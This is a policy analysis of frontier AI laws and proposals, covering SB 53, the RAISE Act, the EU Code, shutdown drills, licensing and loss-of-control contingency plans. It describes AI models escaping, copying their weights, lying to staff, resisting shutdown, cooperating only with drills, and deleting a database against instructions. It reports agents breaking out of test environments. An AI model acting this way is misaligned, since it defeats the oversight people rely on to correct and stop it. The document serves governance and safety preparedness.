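SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". New York and Illinois copied this definition.

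These laws therefore treat loss of control as a possible cause of a catastrophe, not as a catastrophe in itself. This hardly narrows what a framework has to address, since a developer must consider what an escaped model could foreseeably do, and any sudden takeover would probably involve far more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The duty to report applies to critical safety incidents. The legal definition includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only where this causes "death or bodily injury". It also includes a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

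In the earlier example, a model escapes before its retirement and lies to staff. Its developer would probably have to report this because of the deception. But if the model copied itself without deceiving anyone, and nobody was injured, the developer could conclude that it had nothing to report. The European Code is better designed for this case because it expressly counts a model copying its own weights outside the company's control as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

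For other harms, ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the Code's reporting deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved.

None of the state laws fits a gradual takeover, because a government's slow shift away from depending on its citizens' taxes is not a single incident and may not cause any deaths. The European definition of systemic risk, which appears alongside *Article 55* of the AI Act, requires neither a single incident nor deaths, and it includes foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole". A lawyer could argue that it covers gradual disempowerment. But in practice, the Code's account of loss of control concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut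 down a model, which is closer to a sudden takeover.

### A promise that the company must keep

When safety frameworks were voluntary, no AI-specific statute penalized companies for abandoning them. The state laws now require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard, and then releases one without it, the attorney general can sue.

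The laws also require a large developer, whenever it releases a new frontier model, to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators took part. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A model can escape while its developer is still testing it, so large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including unreleased ones. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. In New York, developers can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees.

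California also protects employees who are responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. The same protection applies if they report that they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has fully followed its framework.

A large developer may amend its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No one has to approve the justification. A company could therefore drop a safeguard it found too expensive, explain that competitors had done the same, and still comply with the law.

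### How little could a developer write?

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. Several concern how the developer assesses danger: the standards it follows, the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and its use of outside assessors. Others concern the developer's organisation, such as its internal governance, the security of its model weights and how it updates the framework. The last topic is the risk from using models internally, including the risk that they get around oversight.

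The remaining topic is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". It is the only one that deals directly with what happens after prevention has failed, and the statute says nothing more about what the description must contain. Suppose a developer wrote the following:

> Staff report suspected incidents to the safety team. The team assesses each report, takes appropriate action and notifies the authorities as the law requires.

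This describes an approach to identifying and responding to incidents. It might well be enough to meet the legal requirement, but it would be almost useless to an engineer who noticed at three in the morning that a model was copying itself. She would not learn from it who was on duty, whether she could stop the model without a manager's permission, how long a shutdown would take, or whether anyone had ever tried one. The text also leaves out what to do about copies on other companies' computers and who decides when it is safe to restart the model.

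A prosecutor could argue that an entry of two vague sentences is not enough, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and courts must interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes. But a court would still have to decide how much detail is enough without a list to compare the entry with.

New York offers a slightly better basis for such a case. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The state also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that office may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could require the sort of information the engineer would need, but the act doesn't oblige it to.

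The duty to follow the framework also gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promises to shut down an escaped model within an hour but takes three, it has clearly broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million. A developer that promises only "appropriate action" and takes two days can argue that two days was appropriate. Any competent lawyer would therefore advise the first company to remove the one-hour limit before publishing its framework. Customers, insurers and journalists may push companies to be more specific, since published frameworks are easy to compare, but a company faces no fine for vagueness as long as its framework covers the topic.

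Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because a thief or saboteur could use a full account of their defences. The laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could therefore write a detailed plan and publish it with parts blacked out, instead of writing a vague one.

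### A duty to have a plan and a duty to be safe

SB 53 requires a developer to define thresholds and apply safeguards, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Even a long and detailed framework might therefore describe a dangerous policy. For example, a developer could decide to release any model with less than a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would consider this policy outrageous, but if the developer published the threshold, explained its reasoning, assessed each model honestly and never broke the rule, it is hard to see which part of SB 53 it would violate.

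If a law of this kind applied to food hygiene, a restaurant would have to publish its rules for storing raw chicken and follow them, but it could choose the temperature of the fridge. Customers might avoid a restaurant that chose badly. People who might suffer in an AI catastrophe have much less choice, because most of them will not be customers of the company that causes it.

California's legislators knew about this limit. They wrote in the act's findings that they intend to create more transparency and that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act does not impose a general duty to take that care. It leaves other legal duties in place, so people injured by an AI system might still sue for negligence and use the developer's published framework as evidence. That could deter some recklessness, but a lawsuit could not remedy a permanent takeover.

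New York nearly adopted a duty to be safe. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). The developer with the one-in-ten threshold could have followed its own plan perfectly and still violated this prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the amended version she signed in March 2026 omits the prohibition. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

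Industry pressure helped shape both laws. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that the changes to New York's bill followed a conflict between technology companies and the bill's sponsors, who wanted stronger protections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after the industry lobbied against them. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

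Illinois went further than the other states by requiring a yearly independent audit, but the audit doesn't remove the limit. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore find that the developer with the one-in-ten threshold had complied in full.

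Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Because this duty concerns the risks themselves, a company would breach it if it wrote an excellent plan but left a serious danger unaddressed, or if it faithfully followed a reckless plan. The provider must also evaluate its models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which limits its freedom to choose an easy test.

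This is still weaker than a duty to be safe, because the Act requires developers to reduce risks without specifying by how much. Under the Code, the purpose of a framework is to ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable", but the company proposes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify those criteria and must not go ahead with a model whose risks fail to meet them. The practical difference from California is that the Commission can reject the justification. A developer that proposed a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as acceptable would have to defend that number to the Commission, which can order the recall of a model, among other measures.

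The size of this difference will depend on the Commission. If it accepts whatever criteria companies propose, the European duty will work much like the Californian one, with higher fines. But the Commission can become stricter as evidence accumulates without new legislation, whereas the Californian authorities could not reject a company's idea of acceptable risk until the legislature acted.

### Why did legislators choose disclosure?

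The best defence of the state laws is that nobody yet knows what a good safety rule for frontier models would look like. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies check their claims.

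Flexibility is valuable because AI changes quickly. If California had written a particular safety test into law in 2025, developers might now be spending time on a test that their models could recognise and pass without being safe. Developers can revise a framework within weeks. Regulators may also learn which practices work by comparing several companies' frameworks, and they could later make the best ones compulsory.

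Disclosure also adds little work for developers. The legislature found that the major ones already published frameworks voluntarily, and companies without much revenue are exempt from most of the requirements. The three states' requirements are so similar that one document can largely serve for all of them. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since followed it closely. A much stricter law probably would not have spread so quickly.

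These are good reasons for starting with disclosure, but the argument from learning depends on how much information the laws make available. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses, such as an escape in which nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. Those are the cases regulators could learn from with the least harm. Incident reports are also exempt from public records laws. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information must be anonymized and aggregated. With so few frontier developers, the office may have to choose between revealing which company was involved and saying very little.

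Learning also takes time, and a sudden takeover might not allow enough. Singer and colleagues observe that risks which were hypothetical before SB 53 have become documented concerns, and that models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. So some of the evidence that disclosure was supposed to gather already exists. California's government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In November 2026 it recommended that legislators adopt actual safety and security standards, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

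## What stricter duties have been proposed?

Proposals for stricter law range from requiring a developer to show that it can turn its model off to forbidding anyone to build certain models. The safety standards that California's government recommended in November 2026 fall roughly in the middle. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

| What the developer must do | Who proposed it | Status in early December 2026 |
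|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut its models down | California legislators in 2024; California's government in 2026 | Governor vetoed the 2024 bill; the 2026 version is a recommendation |
| Meet state standards, report every loss of control and disclose its automated AI research | California's government | Recommendation; state lawmakers have drafted bills |
| Submit to federal tests before release | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal bill, not passed |
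| Obtain a licence before training | The campaign group ControlAI | Proposal with no legal force |
| Not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe | Signatories of a public statement in October 2025 | Appeal with no legal force |

### An off switch that works

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The timing was sensible because a model can escape during training, before a shutdown mechanism planned for release would exist.

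In an analysis of the bill, staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models it controlled. They meant this to reassure programmers who download models and run them on their own machines. But the shutdown duty therefore also excluded stolen copies and copies that the model had sent elsewhere.

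The bill passed despite fierce industry opposition. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that critics feared it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, he objected mainly that it covered all large models regardless of risk, instead of focusing on high-risk models of every size. He didn't oppose regulation as such. In his veto message, quoted in a later California State Assembly analysis, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" but that the law should follow from an empirical study of where AI was heading.

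Two years later Newsom returned to the idea, signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order asked state agencies for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent body continually checking that it works. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. By then Newsom had much of the evidence of danger that he had found missing in 2024. That evidence did not show that a kill switch would work, so the order also asked whether one was technically feasible and likely to be effective.

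The obvious way to satisfy such a duty is to hold a drill. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model in its own data centres and on rented cloud servers. An evaluator arrives unannounced, tells the company to stop all of them, and measures how long the last copy takes to stop responding. Any large developer could do this now, although the first attempt might go badly.

A harder drill would assume that something is working against the company. California's November recommendations call for such a drill, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that argues for the plan. Testers would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting it, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the shutdown controls. Nobody can yet offer fully convincing evidence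 on whether a model would resist, because a model that recognises a drill might cooperate with it and still resist in a real emergency. Evaluators can also count only the copies of the model that the company knows about.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, conclude that US officials could not quickly and lawfully stop a rogue AI by cutting off its electricity. Officials would first have to find the hardware, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues also argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A compulsory drill would partly address this gap, because it makes the developer work out the practical steps before an emergency.

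### What California's government recommends

Newsom's order led to an 85-page document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes duties well beyond a switch.

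The state would set baseline standards for every company, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A developer could no longer decide for itself, as it can under SB 53, that a one in ten chance of catastrophe was acceptable. Wiblin reports that the burden of proof would fall on the company. If it could not show that it complied, a court could bar further development until it could.

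Whether a company could supply that proof depends on how the state writes the standards. Some might require a practice, such as limiting access to the model's weights to a short list of staff. An auditor can check the list and the access records, and a well-run company could pass such an audit this year. Other standards might require a result, such as showing that a model tries to escape in fewer than one in a million tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need to run about three million test tasks without a single escape attempt.

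A large developer could afford three million tests, but the result would be meaningful only if the tests resembled real use and the model could not tell the two apart. Even then, if the company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under the limit of one in a million would allow nearly ten attempts a day. The state will probably have to begin with standards for developers' practices, because those can be checked, and accept that a company may follow good practices and still have a dangerous model.

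Companies would have 48 hours to report most critical safety incidents, down from 15 days, and any loss of control would count, whether or not anyone was hurt. The reporting rules would therefore cover the model in the earlier example that copied itself without deceiving anyone. This duty requires the least evidence of all, since a company only has to describe what happened, but the company has to notice the incident first. Newsom's order mentions AI agents that hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. A 48-hour deadline that starts on discovery would not shorten that delay, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

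### Models that are already elsewhere

The plan's containment protocols address takeover most directly. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes them as measures that a company would prepare with its cloud providers. They include halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to the system, with full shutdown as a last resort. Independent testers would check the measures periodically.

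Al Bayan also reports that California's experts concede it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers outside the company. For those cases, the most useful duties apply earlier, to the security of the weights and the permissions a model receives.

The concession creates an awkward choice about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall published weights, so it could never show that it can shut down every copy. If legislators apply the duty to all copies, they will in effect ban developers from publishing the weights of frontier models. If they apply it only to copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did, a company could avoid most of the duty by publishing the weights. Legislators could compromise by requiring stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model through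 its own servers, because only the server release can be reversed.

### Limiting automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. It is called recursive self-improvement when humans have no input. The worry is that each generation would build the next faster than people could check the results. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination. They said their companies were close to automating it fully. Wiblin, who is campaigning for quick legislation, thinks that full automation might become possible by the summer of 2027, and that progress might then be two to twenty times as fast. The wide range reflects how uncertain the speed is.

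California's plan would first require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they devote to AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share if it judged that the risk had become unacceptable. The experts recommend giving the state this power, but they don't recommend an immediate cap. The state cannot yet judge the risk because no Californian law requires companies to provide the figures. Any percentage that legislators chose today would be a guess. It could be low enough to stop useful work, including safety research, or so high that it reassured people without restraining anyone.

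Quarterly reports suit gradual trends much better than sudden jumps. If a company moved half of its computing power to automated research on 1 January, the change would not appear in a report until after the end of March. If research ran ten times as fast during those three months, the company would make two and a half years of progress at the old rate before reporting the change. Legislators could also require immediate notice of any large change.

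A cap on the share of chips a company can use for automated research may also restrain less than it appears to. Under a 10% cap, a company with 100,000 chips can use 10,000 of them for this research. If it doubles its stock every year, after three years it will have 800,000 chips and can use 80,000 without breaking the rule. A cap on the total amount would prevent this, but the state would have to revise it often as better software got more research out of each chip.

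Companies could produce some of the necessary evidence today, because they keep records of what their chips are doing. Classifying that work is much harder. For example, it is unclear whether a model is doing AI research when it repairs a program that the company uses both to serve customers and to train its next model. Wiblin warns that companies could evade a loose definition by relabeling the work. An evaluator would probably have to read samples of the agents' work and compare them with the labels, which is laborious but possible.

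### How close is California to a law?

On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He didn't name them, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* reports that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development and that Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also promised another executive order so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. The order could speed up the state's own work, but imposing these duties on developers would still require legislation.

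In September Newsom signed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a scheme for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. These organisations and auditors could inspect frontier developers, but a general duty on developers to let them in and satisfy them is still a recommendation.

The new legislature convenes on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. In November he promised to write "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law. Wiblin noticed that this list omits the cap on automated research. Becerra may have left it out for brevity, but the cap would also interfere more than the other recommendations with how companies develop their models, so it is the most likely to be dropped in negotiations.

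By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it, but it needs two thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though a few doubters among them could then demand a weaker text. Bills in a special session need only a simple majority. CalMatters reports that these would take effect immediately, while Wiblin says they would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin's account matches the state constitution, which exempts only urgency measures and a few other kinds of law from this delay.

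### Tests before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over information on request, which could include the model's code and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. The fine for 30 days of illegal deployment would therefore be at least $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million for each violation.

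The bill is less strict than it looks, because developers would have to take part in the tests before deploying a model but would not have to pass them. Any company could meet this condition by cooperating. If the tests showed that a model was dangerous, the government would know before the public used it, but would need some other power to stop the release. The bill's sponsors intended the programme partly to inform a permanent system of regulation that Congress could adopt later. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January.

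The same weakness appears in another proposed federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary, describes a compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The duty would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment allowed. A deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but this one would also let a developer release a model before an understaffed CAISI had finished evaluating it.

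A proposed Californian ballot measure asked for even less at this stage. According to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), companies would have to give a new commission a safety plan covering loss of human control and other harms, and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities. Officials would have time to ask questions, but companies could proceed without anyone's agreement.

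The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in 2024 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. New York later dropped a similar ban from the RAISE Act. To be confident of complying with such a ban, a developer would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

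The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to do the harm. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to get a model to copy itself out of a secure network and it fails even at the individual steps, that is fairly good evidence. Once models succeed at the steps, the developer must instead show either that its safeguards would hold against a capable model trying to defeat them, or that the model would not try. Simulated attacks can provide evidence that the safeguards would hold, but they cannot cover every possible attack. Current methods for examining a model's motives are not good enough to show on their own that it would not try. A ban on unreasonable risk is therefore easier to satisfy for weak models and harder to satisfy for the strongest ones, which seems appropriate.

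### Licences before training

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed that developers should need a government licence before they train models above certain computing thresholds. The government would therefore have to decide before there was a model to test. The licence is part of a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed, which goes further than California's experts, who want the power to limit that research.

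The case for licensing training is that some dangers arise before release. A company can use a new model internally for months, and a thief can steal it the day it is finished. An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which was later vetoed, indicates what an applicant might have to show. It offered an exemption to developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. They had to allow a margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training.

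A developer could honestly say this about a model that resembled an existing harmless one, but not about a model intended to surpass all others. Engineers can use smaller training runs to estimate fairly accurately how well a large model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting which skills it will acquire. If the licence required proof of what the model would be unable to do, no frontier developer could get one, and the licensing system would in effect ban frontier models.

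Regulators cannot predict before training what a finished model will be able to do, but they could license training in stages and make a smaller prediction at each one. The developer would train the model with a tenth of the planned computing power, stop for tests, and receive permission for the next portion only if the results were acceptable. It would also have to meet conditions that an inspector can check in advance, such as secure storage of the weights and a successful shutdown drill. Staged licensing would not catch an ability that appeared suddenly between two stages, and frequent stops would make training slower and more expensive.

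Legislators have so far avoided requiring licences. SB 1047 created no licensing regime and did not ban models above a certain amount of computing power, and the committee analysis presented this as a point in the bill's favour.

### A ban until there is consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

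No developer could satisfy this condition alone, because it depends on what other scientists believe. Nobody can satisfy it now, because experts disagree even about whether superintelligence is possible. Critics can fairly ask how a consensus would form about systems that the law forbids anyone to build. Supporters can reply that researchers would learn from weaker systems. If researchers could reliably explain why present models deceive their testers, and predict when the next model would do so, they would move closer to a consensus without building anything superhuman. If they can't do this with weaker systems, building stronger ones seems unwise.

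The definition of superintelligence is a more practical problem. A developer may not know that a model is superintelligent until after training it. By then the developer has broken the law and may have lost control of the model. A workable ban would have to forbid something an inspector can recognise earlier, such as very large training runs or fully automated research. Such a ban would also prohibit some systems that would have been harmless.

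### Cost, competition and flight

Cost is a weak objection to the milder duties. If an independent evaluation cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and the committee that analysed SB 1047 noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Delay is more expensive. If a new model would add $2 billion to a company's annual revenue, each month of delay would cost the company about $167 million, and the public would also go without the model's benefits. Delay accounts for most of the cost of licences and bans.

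Small firms might suffer more than large ones because they have fewer lawyers and less money to spend on compliance. High thresholds mostly solve this problem for the milder duties, since a firm that can afford a $100 million training run can also afford an evaluation. Licences are more troubling because an investor may be unwilling to fund a start-up's first large model until the start-up has a licence, while established companies have the staff and records to apply at once. Regulators could reduce this advantage by deciding quickly and publishing what evidence they accept, but they probably wouldn't remove it.

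The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* used both computing power and training cost to decide which models it covered. Newsom's complaint about these thresholds in 2024 was reasonable but incomplete, because the cost threshold had a less obvious flaw. If a training run that cost just over $100 million one year cost $60 million the next because chips had become cheaper, an equally powerful model would no longer be covered. A state agency could revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation unless legislators amended them. Letting the agency revise the dollar amounts too would have fixed this.

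Companies might also leave California. Wiblin replies that they could not move all their researchers out within a few months, and that the state's rules can apply, within limits, to any company that does business there. The first point depends on his expectation that the critical period is very near, since a company could certainly move over five or ten years. The second would hold for longer because few developers would give up California's customers. But he expects companies to challenge the laws in court, arguing that the state is reaching beyond its borders, restricting free speech or denying them due process over shutdowns.

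How easily a company can escape a duty depends on what triggers the duty. If it applies when a company sells access to a model, a company that moves its laboratory to Nevada or Singapore must still comply in order to sell to Californian customers. If it applies when a company trains a model or uses one internally for research, the company could do that work elsewhere and sell only the finished product in California. A single state would therefore find it much harder to sustain a training licence or a cap on automated research than a rule about releases. A ban on superintelligence would need the agreement of every country capable of building it.

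## What would a contingency plan for loss of control contain?

A contingency plan sets out what to do if licences, tests and bans fail to keep a model under control. It should tell people how to notice the problem, check that it is real, alert someone with the authority to act, contain the system, remove the threat and recover. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of the US government's readiness, drew on cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly when they will occur or what form they will take.

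### Which emergency is it for?

A plan has to define the emergency so that people know when to start using it. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This could count as a loss of control under the European Code of Practice, whose definition depends on whether people can reliably direct a model. It would not count under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because regaining control was easy.

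Studies of emergency response also disagree about which incidents to cover. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) include any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) ask whether the operator can still prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophes, as do Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, who mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues mostly use "preparedness" to mean prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant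 building codes rather than fire escapes.

Their methods also differ. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues relied on four closed-door discussions with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations. Zhang and colleagues compared Chinese rules with foreign laws and companies' own policies, which deal mainly with prevention. Gruetzemacher developed his categories through argument and analogies with nuclear strategy and stock exchanges, and has not tested them on real incidents.

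Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They set the boundary between a "deviation" and a "bounded" loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US homeland security assessment. They wanted to measure both how severe each scenario was and how hard it was to stop, but used the same economic estimate for both. Their chart therefore cannot show an incident that does little economic damage but can't be stopped, or one that does a lot of damage but is easy to stop, and these need very different plans.

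A broad definition of loss of control seems best for a company's engineers, who would lose only a few hours' work to a false alarm, but it would be reckless for a government considering whether to cut off a national network. A sensible plan would therefore have several levels of alarm, each with its own definition and permitted measures.

### Detection

The developer's monitoring staff will usually have the first chance to notice a loss of control. They need to know what to look for, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators:

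- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a goal that the system learned wrongly in training
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

The method comes from Cold War intelligence agencies, which agreed in advance what signs might precede a missile launch and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say evidence of all seven AI warning signs has already appeared in experiments or deployed systems.

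They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, only researchers have seen the indicators. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. This scale could help a government judge how serious the risk is in a given year. It is less helpful over a single night, because one escape could make the official level out of date before anyone revised it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, whereas Gruetzemacher thinks some cases could develop faster than people can make decisions. If he is right, some alarms will have to trigger an automatic response as well as alert a person.

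The information needed to detect a loss of control is often missing. Somani and colleagues write that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and that people can run and modify open models with hardly any oversight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power should watch for signs that an AI system is copying itself. This would help only if those companies already knew whom to alert.

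Staff may also see several pieces of evidence without connecting them. An unexplained bill for computing time on Monday and a disabled monitor on Thursday might each look like a nuisance. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise existing AI laws for assessing incidents one at a time. They recommend grouping minor incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with computer failures.

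### Verification

Researchers have neglected verification more than any other stage. Gruetzemacher's framework omits both detection and verification, and China's official sequence, which Zhang and colleagues follow, has no separate verification stage.

Technical staff who did not build the model are best placed to investigate the alarm, with an outside evaluator on call. They must find out whether a human intruder or an ordinary bug could explain it, and how many copies of the model are running and where. In the earlier example, the model due for retirement lied to staff about what had happened, so investigators need records that the model cannot alter. If the company normally uses the same model to read its logs, it also needs another way to read them, and it must arrange all this beforehand.

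How sure responders must be before acting should depend on how drastic the measure is. Suspicion is enough to isolate one server. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before anyone shut down a country's critical infrastructure, but he acknowledges that responders probably could not reach it quickly. They may therefore have the least time for verification when considering the most drastic measures.

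### Escalation

Someone then has to decide to act, perhaps the company's duty manager, its chief executive or a minister. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten documented incidents. Under these criteria, five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. The one they classify as loss of control, which involved a strategically misaligned agent, warranted only an alert. They argue that many legal triggers fail because they require confirmed harm, which happens on other people's systems, where the developer often cannot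 see it.

As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that always require escalation, including theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They think automatic escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. The escape of a frontier model could easily meet all three conditions. A company could apply the same idea internally by requiring any engineer who finds an unauthorised copy of a model to alert an executive immediately, even at night, without first proving that the copy has hurt anyone.

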